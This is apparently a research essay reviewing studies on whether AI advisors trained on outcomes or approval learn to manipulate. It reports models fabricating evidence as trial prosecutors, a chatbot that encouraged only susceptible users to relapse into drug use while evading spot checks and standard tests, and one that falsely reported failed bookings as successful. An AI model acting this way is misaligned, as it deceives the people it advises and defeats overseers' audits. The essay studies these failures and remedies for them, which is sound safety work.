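In that model, an analyst who wanted investors to have the right valuation would have no reason to inflate the report. Economists study such cases through "cheap talk", meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the recipient can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis.

In the standard example, the advisor knows a number between 0 and 1. The recipient wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the advisor wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed bias, b. If b is zero, the two have the same aim, so the advisor can report the exact number and the recipient can act on it. Exaggerating would hurt them both.

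If b is greater than zero, exact reports aren't credible, because an advisor whose reports were believed would add a little to every one. Vaguer messages can still be credible. With b = 0.12, the most informative arrangement has only two messages, "low" for numbers below 0.26 and "high" for the rest. The recipient chooses 0.13, the middle of the lower range, on hearing "low", and 0.63 on hearing "high". An advisor who sees exactly 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is equally far from both, so an advisor who sees a lower or higher number gains nothing by sending the wrong message. With b = 0.01, up to seven messages can be credible. When b is 0.25 or more, no message carries any information.

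Kartik and colleagues describe the bias in this setting as self-defeating. The recipient knows about the bias and allows for it, so the advisor can't mislead them on average. The bias only reduces how much the recipient learns.

But shared aims do not guarantee honest communication. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that cheap talk always allows a "babbling" outcome, in which messages carry no information. If the recipient expects noise, they ignore the advisor, who then has no reason to be informative. Honesty is enough when the recipient also trusts the advisor and interprets the message correctly.

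The pressure to manipulate therefore arises only when the recipient distrusts the advisor, has different aims, or makes an error. An AI advisor rewarded for results could easily face all three. Many patients will give its advice too little weight, and some will misread it. Aims can differ even when the reward seems to match what the patient wants. A patient may want lower blood pressure but also want to avoid the dizziness that a drug causes. If the reward counts only blood pressure, the system has the kind of bias that b represents, in this case towards treatment.

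### Advisors that flatter

An advisor can also gain by telling people what they want to hear, rather than pushing them towards something they would not otherwise have believed. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that values both accuracy and how well off the user feels. Such an AI has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

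Users who understand this can correct for the predictable tilt, but they still learn less because the AI's messages vary less with the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake agreement for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. In the model, the damage is worst when preferences and beliefs diverge, as with someone who hopes a policy works but suspects that it doesn't, rather than when people already believe what they would like to be true, as in an echo chamber. Better-informed people receive less tilted advice.

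A system can flatter a user with only true statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes flattery as a bias in selection, in which the system offers true examples that fit the user's idea and omits those that would challenge it. The user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. A developer who checks only whether each statement is accurate will miss this bias.

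The effects in practice may be milder than the theory suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary chatbot framed its advice to suit people's initial leanings, yet talking to it made their choices less polarised on average. Choices became less polarised by a statistically significant amount in 10 of 30 decision tasks, and more polarised in only one. Advice framed to suit a user's initial leaning can still contain enough information to move them away from it.

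The training signal affects which kind of distortion is rewarded. A system rewarded for approval or uptake can gain by agreeing with people. A system rewarded for results gains little by endorsing a bad plan, but it may still flatter people to make them more willing to accept a better one.

### Whether reputation punishes manipulation

An obvious objection is that people who discover that an AI system has misled them will stop listening to it, and adherence will fall. This objection is especially serious for the exaggeration example, which ignores the effect on how people respond to later advice.

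But reputation works only if people find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI system. The system argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the consistently helpful system 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful system persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the study concludes that a good record gave no advantage.

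These were short conversations about puzzles, with little at stake, and people might watch an advisor more closely when their health or money is involved. But outside the laboratory, people often get worse feedback on whether advice was right. For example, a patient who takes a drug to prevent a stroke and doesn't have one will never know whether they would have had one without the drug.

Bad results also damage a system's reputation more reliably than bad methods do. If a system exaggerates a danger to make someone take a drug that helps them, the patient gets better and has reason to trust the system more. Flattery may improve a system's reputation directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, and argues that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy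 because it increases engagement. In the conversations Jones and colleagues studied, flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, but this correlation may partly reflect advisors praising people who were already changing their minds.

Honest advisors can also lose trust. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) ran a game in which one player repeatedly advised another on whether a hidden pot was red or blue. The advisor saw more evidence each round, but some advisors earned money by pushing one colour. In theory, a player with no other information should always follow the advice. Participants followed it only about 75% of the time, and less often when the advisor changed the recommendation or had repeated it for many rounds. If patients react the same way, a system that openly revises its advice when the evidence changes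 will lose some adherence that it could have kept by concealing the revision. The dilemma between changing and repeating a recommendation was less pronounced with automated advisors, whose advice people followed more often.

A developer could make reputation matter in training by rewarding results over a long relationship instead of a single conversation. The system would then lose reward if it lost someone's trust, but it would also have more opportunities to influence that person gradually. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about recommender systems, which can't addict a user in one step but might do so over many.

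### When belief is not the obstacle

Persuasion raises adherence only when people fail to act because they don't believe the advice. Adherence is the share of recipients who accept the advice multiplied by the share of those who then carry it out. If 25% accept it and 80% of them act, adherence is 20%, and persuading everyone would raise it to 80%. If 90% accept it and about 22% of them act, adherence is also 20%, but persuading everyone would raise it only to about 22%.

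The American city departments that left successful letters unused resemble the second case. A system rewarded for results there has more to gain by drafting the letter, scheduling it or finding someone to take responsibility for it. This limits the argument for a pressure towards manipulation, but a system could still invent a deadline to manipulate a busy manager into acting on advice the manager already believes.

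### From incentive to behaviour

An incentive also does not guarantee that a system will act on it. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive exists when a behaviour would increase the reward during training. A system may never learn that behaviour, because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settles on another strategy that works well enough. If the system's messages barely affect anyone, manipulation adds little reward, so training does little to reinforce it.

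There is some direct evidence that language models do not always act on an incentive. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight models in the advisor's role in the cheap-talk game, told them the true number and their bias, and asked for a message. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, whereas the theory predicts vague messages. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports came within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

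This strategy hides nothing from a recipient who knows the bias, because they can subtract it. Exaggerating therefore gained the models nothing against the statistical decoder that stood in for the recipient, though a person who took the reports literally would have been misled by the full amount of the bias. Inability does not explain why the models missed the strategic solution. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many messages the most informative arrangement had, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

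The prompts only described a payoff to these models, and none of the models received more reward for moving the recipient further. Training on outcomes creates pressure even if no prompt mentions a payoff, so experiments that train models to persuade test more directly whether they learn to manipulate.

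## What happens when models are trained to persuade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials and rewarded them for making a juror more confident that the defendant was guilty. The cases were real, heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913.

Each of the 1,221 cases had a fixed list of evidence that only the prosecutor could see. The prosecutor argued over three rounds, and after each round another model, playing the juror, stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers used 1,121 cases for training and kept 100 for testing. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,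 the reward was the belief shift:

reward = juror's final probability of guilt − juror's starting probability.

The reward did not depend on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the argument was honest, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. The fixed list made dishonesty easier to detect than in an open debate, because the researchers could count as a fabrication any witness, document or date the prosecutor mentioned that was in neither the list nor the charge.

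The neutral version of the juror started at a 50% probability of guilt. The stubborn version started at 10% and was instructed to change its mind reluctantly. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by an average of 49 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B raised it by 37. After 100 steps of training, both models raised it by 86 points out of a possible 90. This left the juror about 96% sure of guilt on average, across cases with strong and weak evidence alike.

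Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one Victorian-era case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B told the juror about a handwritten note and a "public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence.

By the end of training, Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of trials if it had trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all trials if it had trained against the stubborn one. This fits the earlier argument that an advisor gains more from exaggerating when the recipient gives its advice less weight. But the stubborn juror's instructions may also have contributed. It was told to discount vague arguments and hold out for "compelling, specific, and well-supported proof of guilt", and an invented note looks like that kind of proof. A patient who refuses a drug because she fears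 its side effects is reluctant for a different reason, and invented proof might not persuade her.

After the courtroom training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two settings that were not part of the training, one about nutrition and one about selling a house, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In the nutrition setting, the model played a nutritionist trying to get a patient to improve their energy levels. It was given up to five statements to use, some true (exercise helps) and some false (cutting out all carbohydrates helps). This setting is the closest the study comes to medical advice, because much of what the nutritionist had to say was true and useful. The test was narrow, though, with only 28 variants of one conversation. The audit also counted specific details missing from the supplied statements as fabrications, so some of them may have been true.

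### Why the models made things up

Models could also earn the reward without fabrication. Wei and colleagues sorted persuasion into 42 strategies. They classed 31 as aligned and the 11 that distort the facts or coerce the juror as misaligned. They then used 8,800 trials to see which strategies were associated with a higher final probability of guilt, after adjusting for the case, model and prompt type. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's conclusion had some of the strongest associations, but plain logical argument was also associated with larger belief shifts. Training could lead a model to use whichever of these was easiest to find.

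Two features of the set-up made fabrication unusually easy. First, the juror was told that the prosecutor might hold some evidence back but that anything it revealed was true, and the juror had no way to check, so an invented document was as convincing as a real one. Second, the list of real evidence was short, so once a prosecutor had used it, the only way to present more was to make it up. An AI system recommending a well-studied drug has far more true material to draw on, and its recipients can look some of it up.

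The line between aligned and misaligned strategies is also debatable. Telling the juror that the evidence puts the probability of guilt above 90% counts as coercion, which seems harsh, while time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear count as aligned. The finding that training increased the number of different misaligned strategies per trial by more than 25% depends on these choices much more than the count of fabricated claims does.

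To find out whether fabricated claims were lies or mistakes, the researchers collected 100 of them from each of three points in training (the start, the middle and the end). They then asked the version of the model from each point whether the claims were true. They asked either outside the trial, with the evidence list in view, or during it, by interrupting with a question from the judge that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully. If the model answered that a claim was false, its use in the trial looked like deception, and if the model answered that it was true, the researchers called it hallucination.

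Training seems to have made the models both bolder and more confused. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, which suggests that the fabrications had become more blatant. But on any given set of claims, late-stage models were worse at recognising which were false, and all the models did worse during the trial than outside it. The courtroom results are harder to interpret, because a model that vouches for its own fabrication in front of the judge may be keeping up a lie rather than failing to recognise it.

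### What reduced the fabrication

The simplest remedy was to tell the prosecutor which strategies it could and could not use. Before any persuasion training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning the models to imitate 614 examples of argument without misaligned strategies helped more. With examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively. But once training rewarded the models for shifting beliefs, they quickly went back to misaligned strategies. Their written reasoning sometimes listed the forbidden strategies correctly just before the argument used them.

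Teaching the models to recognise fabrication had even less effect. They learned to identify fabricated claims almost perfectly but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before, so confusion about what counts as fabrication can't have been the main cause of those strategies.

What did work was changing the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that an automated judge found in a trial:

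reward = belief shift − 0.3 × (number of kinds of misaligned strategy used).

They trained the models this way for 200 steps, with the list of permitted strategies in the prompt.

| Preparation before penalised training | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3-4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| None | Qwen3-8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
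| Clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The models became both more persuasive and more honest, and the best versions struck a balance similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. However, they were much less persuasive than models trained without the penalty. Training without it had raised the belief shift by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B.

The penalty was also better at stopping coercion than distortion, and its design may be part of the reason. A fabrication that moves the juror from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.4 to the model's reward and incurs a penalty of 0.3, so the model still gains 0.1. Because the penalty counts each kind of strategy only once, a second fabricated witness adds nothing to it. A penalty for each false claim might work better, though it would depend even more on the judge catching them. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts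 on 30 trials, but they could see the verdicts first, which probably made agreement more likely.

### Manipulating only the people it works on

A developer can check for fabrication if the model behaves the same way with everyone, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it may not. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. This reward measures users' approval rather than how much their beliefs changed.

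In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, despite its earlier safety training. The researchers then made the users more realistic, so that only 2% rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible 2% from background details about each user, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

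Spot checks could easily miss this. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would typically see only two affected users, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also found no difference between this model and the original.

In another setting, more directly about uptake, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made the users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up was unrealistic, because the users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly.

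Their attempts to prevent manipulation had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's manipulation, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in another, where the chatbot's booking tool always failed, training without the filter taught the model to say that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, the model was still rewarded for not admitting the failure, so it learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by mentioning bad weather.

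When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, and often treated deception as acceptable for that purpose. This written reasoning may not reflect what produces the model's answers. But a model trained to give correct advice could offer the same justification much more plausibly.

### Does it work on people?

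All the jurors and users so far were language models, which are doubtful stand-ins for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with its actual effect on people, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. This difference could have inflated the reward for fabricated documents at the Old Bailey, since a document is a sign of credibility. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model trained to persuade one language model also became better at persuading others, but the models it persuaded may all have shared the same weaknesses.

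The largest study with people is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked about one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, the newest of which was from spring 2025. The model tried to move them towards an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

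The researchers also trained a separate model on real people's responses in 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and send the one with the best prediction. Selecting replies this way isn't reinforcement learning, but it puts similar pressure on what the chatbot says. The method increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.32 points on average. A small Llama model went from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

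Information was the best predictor of how much a model persuaded people. Models prompted to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

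The claims became less reliable as they became more numerous. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information, compared with 78% with other prompts. Selecting the most persuasive replies also lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of combining every feature that increased persuasion.

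| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |

People in the most persuasive conversations would therefore hear about three times as many accurate claims as usual and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

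False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that models produce less reliable material when they have to produce a lot of it. If so, a developer could remove many of the false claims without making a model much less persuasive. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

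In the courtroom, by contrast, fabrication was associated with larger belief shifts. The juror believed everything it heard and the real evidence soon ran out, and neither is true of a political conversation. I expect most medical advice to be more like the political conversations in this respect.

Researchers don't yet agree on which kind of training makes a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts by differently trained models. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage of training. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues had found roughly the reverse: imitating successful examples had no effect on persuasion, while selecting the better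 reply helped. The two results are hard to compare because Dalmiere and colleagues used one-off texts and started from a model they had first trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing.

### Whether manipulative tactics help

Inaccurate claims are only one kind of manipulation. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues looked at tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and casting doubt on other sources. They gave Gemini 3 Pro different instructions, rather than training a model to persuade, and measured the effects on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

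Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the version described earlier, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive them. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion with what they believed were real consequences. They could give up part of their bonus payment for a political cause, stake it on an investment strategy, or spend it on a trial of a food supplement.

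The percentages below follow from the study's published counts and odds ratios. The figures for switching sides cover only people who began on the other side.

| | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy: gave up money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
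| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects in finance. In public policy it changed opinions and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the model without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards overall, and it did worse at strengthening the views of people who already leaned toward the position it argued for. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were also more convincing than the cards in the other domains.

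The model used manipulative tactics much more often when told to. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people switched sides, signed a petition or donated. The clearest exception was health, where the instruction to manipulate raised switching from 41% to 55%. The researchers did not measure how often the model used these tactics there.

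More tactics did not mean more success, possibly because some of them backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, but people who encountered them were less likely to change their minds or act. Disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more belief change. These correlations are weak, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The automated judge that counted the tactics was right 95% of the time in clear cases, but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

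If the correlations reflect cause and effect, rewarding belief change would reinforce the tactics that work rather than all manipulative tactics, and those that work could be the less obvious ones. A developer who watched for threats and guilt trips might see them decline while the model became better at undermining other sources of advice.

A smaller trial also found that a hidden goal matters more than tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with an AI system. On emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend, 42.3% moved to a harmful option after talking to a system with a hidden goal, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral system. When the system with the hidden goal also had a list of psychological tactics, the figure was 41.5%. The pattern was similar for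 financial decisions. More than three quarters of people in the manipulated groups still described the system as helpful.

Neither trial shows how much of the effect came from manipulation, because neither had a comparison group in which an AI system argued openly and honestly for the same side. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to a model moved people 41–52% more than reading a single message by the same model. Some of the advantage over the cards therefore probably comes from the conversation itself, and an honest advisor would have that advantage too.

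### When the advice is correct

Most of these experiments assigned the model a side, whether or not that side was right. The prosecutors always argued for guilt, and the political chatbots defended whatever position they were given. A model assigned the wrong side has fewer true points to make, so it has more reason to make up false ones. An experiment relevant to adoption gaps would reward the model only when its advice is correct and a reluctant person accepts it. A limited search found no study that had trained a model this way.

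Models might be less dishonest if they were rewarded for persuading people only when their advice was correct. There are usually many true arguments for correct advice, and in the political conversations people responded to information, but no more to false information than to true. But this reward only guarantees that the conclusion is right, so a model could still give false reasons for it.

The nearest evidence comes from models arguing with other models. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered difficult multiple-choice questions and then faced three rounds of persuasion. Arguments for the right answer raised its accuracy from 56% to 94% by correcting 85% of its wrong answers. Arguments for a wrong answer lowered its accuracy to 27%, as it gave up 51% of its right answers. The same techniques worked much better when the persuader was right, but they often worked when it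 was wrong. The study didn't reward the persuader for changing answers, so it can't show what the persuader would have learned from that reward.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) trained the recipient instead, so that it would accept good corrections and resist bad ones. A test of the missing case could start with such a recipient, reward the advisor only for correct advice that the recipient accepts, vary the recipient's reluctance, and count the false claims as training goes on. Researchers would then need to check the results with people.

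## Where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Counting false claims catches only some manipulation, because an advisor can mislead people with true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells another person about recent plane crashes to keep them off a plane. The crashes happened, but the listener comes away with a distorted idea of the danger. To count this as manipulation, researchers need a definition that doesn't depend on falsehood.

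Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and they mostly agree that it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, which leaves people no reasonable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle wrote and revised in 2026, lists many everyday tactics that fall between the two, including exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, sulking, and making people doubt their own judgement. These tactics are so varied that each definition seems to miss some of them.

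### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator deliberately steers a person's decision by exploiting some weakness in how they decide, in a way they don't notice and couldn't easily discover. This definition works well for targeted advertising. A doctor who advertises contact details on a health website isn't manipulating anyone. But if a psychiatrist's advertisement reaches only people who seem to be depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst, Susser and colleagues would call it manipulative, even if every word is true.

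Susser and colleagues' definition does less well with open pressure. They suspect that open guilt trips and similar tactics are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone isn't trying to hide anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical example that raises the same problem, taken from a 1986 book by Faden, Beauchamp and King. A doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor has openly raised adherence without giving the patient any better reason to think that the drug will help.

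Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that manipulating people leads them astray. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the relevant ones, their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions fit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to move them further from these ideals. This explains why the same method can be honest in one case and manipulative in another. Suppose Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she might lose her job so that she will be too anxious to argue. He is manipulating her, even though what he says is true. It is not manipulative to describe a famine vividly so that a listener will care about it as much as it deserves.

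Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own view of what is true, relevant and appropriate, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. On this view, an advertiser who sincerely believes in a worthless product doesn't manipulate customers, even by playing on their emotions. Noggle accepts this, but adds that the advertiser may be doing wrong in some other way.

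Noggle's account is also hard to apply to the well-meaning exaggerator described earlier, who reports 16 so that a sceptical listener will settle on the true value of 10. The exaggerator wants to move the listener towards the truth, which looks like honest counsel on this account. But the listener also ends up with a false belief about what the exaggerator thinks, so the verdict depends on which belief matters more.

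In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) asks whether an influence "sufficiently" engages people's capacity for reflection. One of his examples is a campaign warning people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they take some precaution. If the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, about 50,000 people would have to take the precaution to prevent one death. The warning is true, but "triple" is far more alarming than the numbers behind it. Sunstein considers the warning mildly manipulative, though possibly justified if it saves lives across a large population.

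The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement. Sunstein includes it because his definition would otherwise cover a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice. Barnhill, in *I’d Like to Teach the World to Think*, objects that the problem with manipulation isn't always too little reflection. Some responses rightly involve no deliberation, and a manipulator can exploit them by supplying "bad inputs". For instance, people don't need to deliberate before they feel sorry for a crying stranger, so if the stranger is faking, the problem is the fake tears rather than the lack of deliberation.

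Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen sees manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser extent, with no sharp boundary. Barnhill makes the more practical suggestion of identifying the feature that people object to and asking whether it is a problem.

### Four marks for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach to AI systems, using the four features of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They separate intent from incentive because a system may never act on its incentives. They say a system has intent if its behaviour can be understood as the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence over them.

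Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can't measure it just by asking people, who may misunderstand the system or may say it influenced them because the question prompted them to. To measure harm, researchers have to compare how people fared with how they would have fared otherwise. Comparing people with their earlier selves is a poor substitute, because people also change when they read the news, often for the better.

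The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users had all four features. User approval raised its reward, it systematically picked out the few users who would reward bad advice, those users had no way to know this, and it encouraged some of them to return to drug use. An advisor trained on health outcomes might instead frighten a patient into taking a drug she needs. It could have the first three features, but because the patient ends up healthier, it would have the fourth only if process harm counts.

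Intent is the hardest of the four to apply, because a trained system may have nothing like a human intention to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Michael Klenk that avoids this problem. On Klenk's view, manipulators are negligent because they use whatever method works, without regard for whether it shows people any reasons. An outcome reward likewise depends only on results, not on whether the system showed people any reasons. A developer who trains on outcomes and takes no other precautions could therefore produce a manipulative system without anyone intending it.

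### Hard cases for an advisor

Many tactics that raise adherence are manipulative only in some circumstances. The three accounts give roughly these answers for five of them.

| Tactic | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Manipulative if people are unlikely to notice it | Manipulative if meant to make people act against their own judgement | Usually acceptable if nothing is hidden |
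| Peer ranking | Manipulative if it relies on unnoticed conformity | Manipulative if the advisor thinks the comparison is irrelevant | Acceptable if true |
| True but frightening story | Manipulative if the strategy is concealed | Manipulative if meant to cause more fear than the danger warrants | Manipulative if fear crowds out thought |
| Selective evidence | Manipulative if the selection is concealed | Manipulative if the advisor omits something it thinks relevant | Manipulative if people can't weigh the choice fairly |
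| Repeated reminders | Not manipulative if their purpose is obvious | Manipulative if meant to wear people down | Acceptable for things people have forgotten |

Suppose a clinic books a vaccination for every eligible patient, and anyone who doesn't want it has to cancel. Some patients will attend partly out of inertia. Sunstein argues that such defaults aren't generally manipulative. Some default is unavoidable, and a system in which patients have to ask for an appointment relies on inertia too. People also reject defaults they dislike when opting out is easy.

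The unavoidability argument doesn't justify every default. A clinic that has to choose some default could still do wrong by choosing one because patients won't notice it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison of a man on a crowded subway train on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Susser and colleagues think that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative for this sort of reason, while a nutrition label is not. The clinic could answer most of the objection with a letter that explains the booking and gives a quick way to cancel.

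The accounts disagree more sharply about peer rankings. Suppose a letter tells a doctor that she prescribes more antibiotics than 90% of her colleagues. Susser and colleagues count cues that exploit conformity as tools of manipulation, whereas Sunstein thinks that what other people do can be a proper part of reflection. Noggle's idea of relevance helps here. If her colleagues treat similar patients, the ranking is evidence that she prescribes too much. If she runs a clinic for people with chronic lung infections, the ranking means very little, and an advisor that has this information and sends the letter anyway is using a true fact to mislead her.

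A frightening story can also make someone's beliefs more accurate or less accurate. Suppose that stopping a drug raises a patient's ten-year risk of stroke from 5% to 8%, and an advisor tells her about a man who stopped taking it and lost the ability to speak. The story may bring her closer to the right level of concern if she thought stopping was harmless, but it takes her further from it if she already thought a stroke was almost certain. If the advisor also gives her both percentages, she can weigh the story against them, although a vivid case may still outweigh the numbers. An advisor that withholds the percentages because they would reassure her is manipulating her on any of the three accounts.

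All advice is selective, and a doctor who described every trial of a drug would leave most patients no better informed. Noggle's example of misleading selection is a charity collector who describes the good cause but doesn't mention that a very high share of donations goes to overheads such as large salaries. An advisor can usefully ask whether it left out a fact because the fact might change the person's mind. It might reasonably leave out a trivial side effect, but it should not hide from a roofer that a drug causes dizziness.

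A reminder helps someone who forgot, and Sunstein sees no manipulation in reminding people that a bill is due. But a fifth message to someone who has already refused contains no new reason and works, if at all, by making refusal tiresome. Noggle's more recent account, which the encyclopedia summarises, treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. It covers this kind of pressure because giving in against one's own better judgement is a mistake. Software can easily keep sending messages, so an AI advisor needs a rule about when to stop. It could treat a refusal as final unless the evidence or the patient's condition changes.

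### Would the influence survive disclosure?

A rough check for manipulation is to imagine the advisor telling the recipient exactly what it is doing and why. An advisor could say "I'm giving you the trial results because they show that the drug works" without losing influence. It would probably lose some if it said "I'm telling you about this stroke because it was the most frightening case I could find".

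The check follows from the view that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like any other factor in the decision. Sunstein observes that people who find out they have been manipulated tend to feel used.

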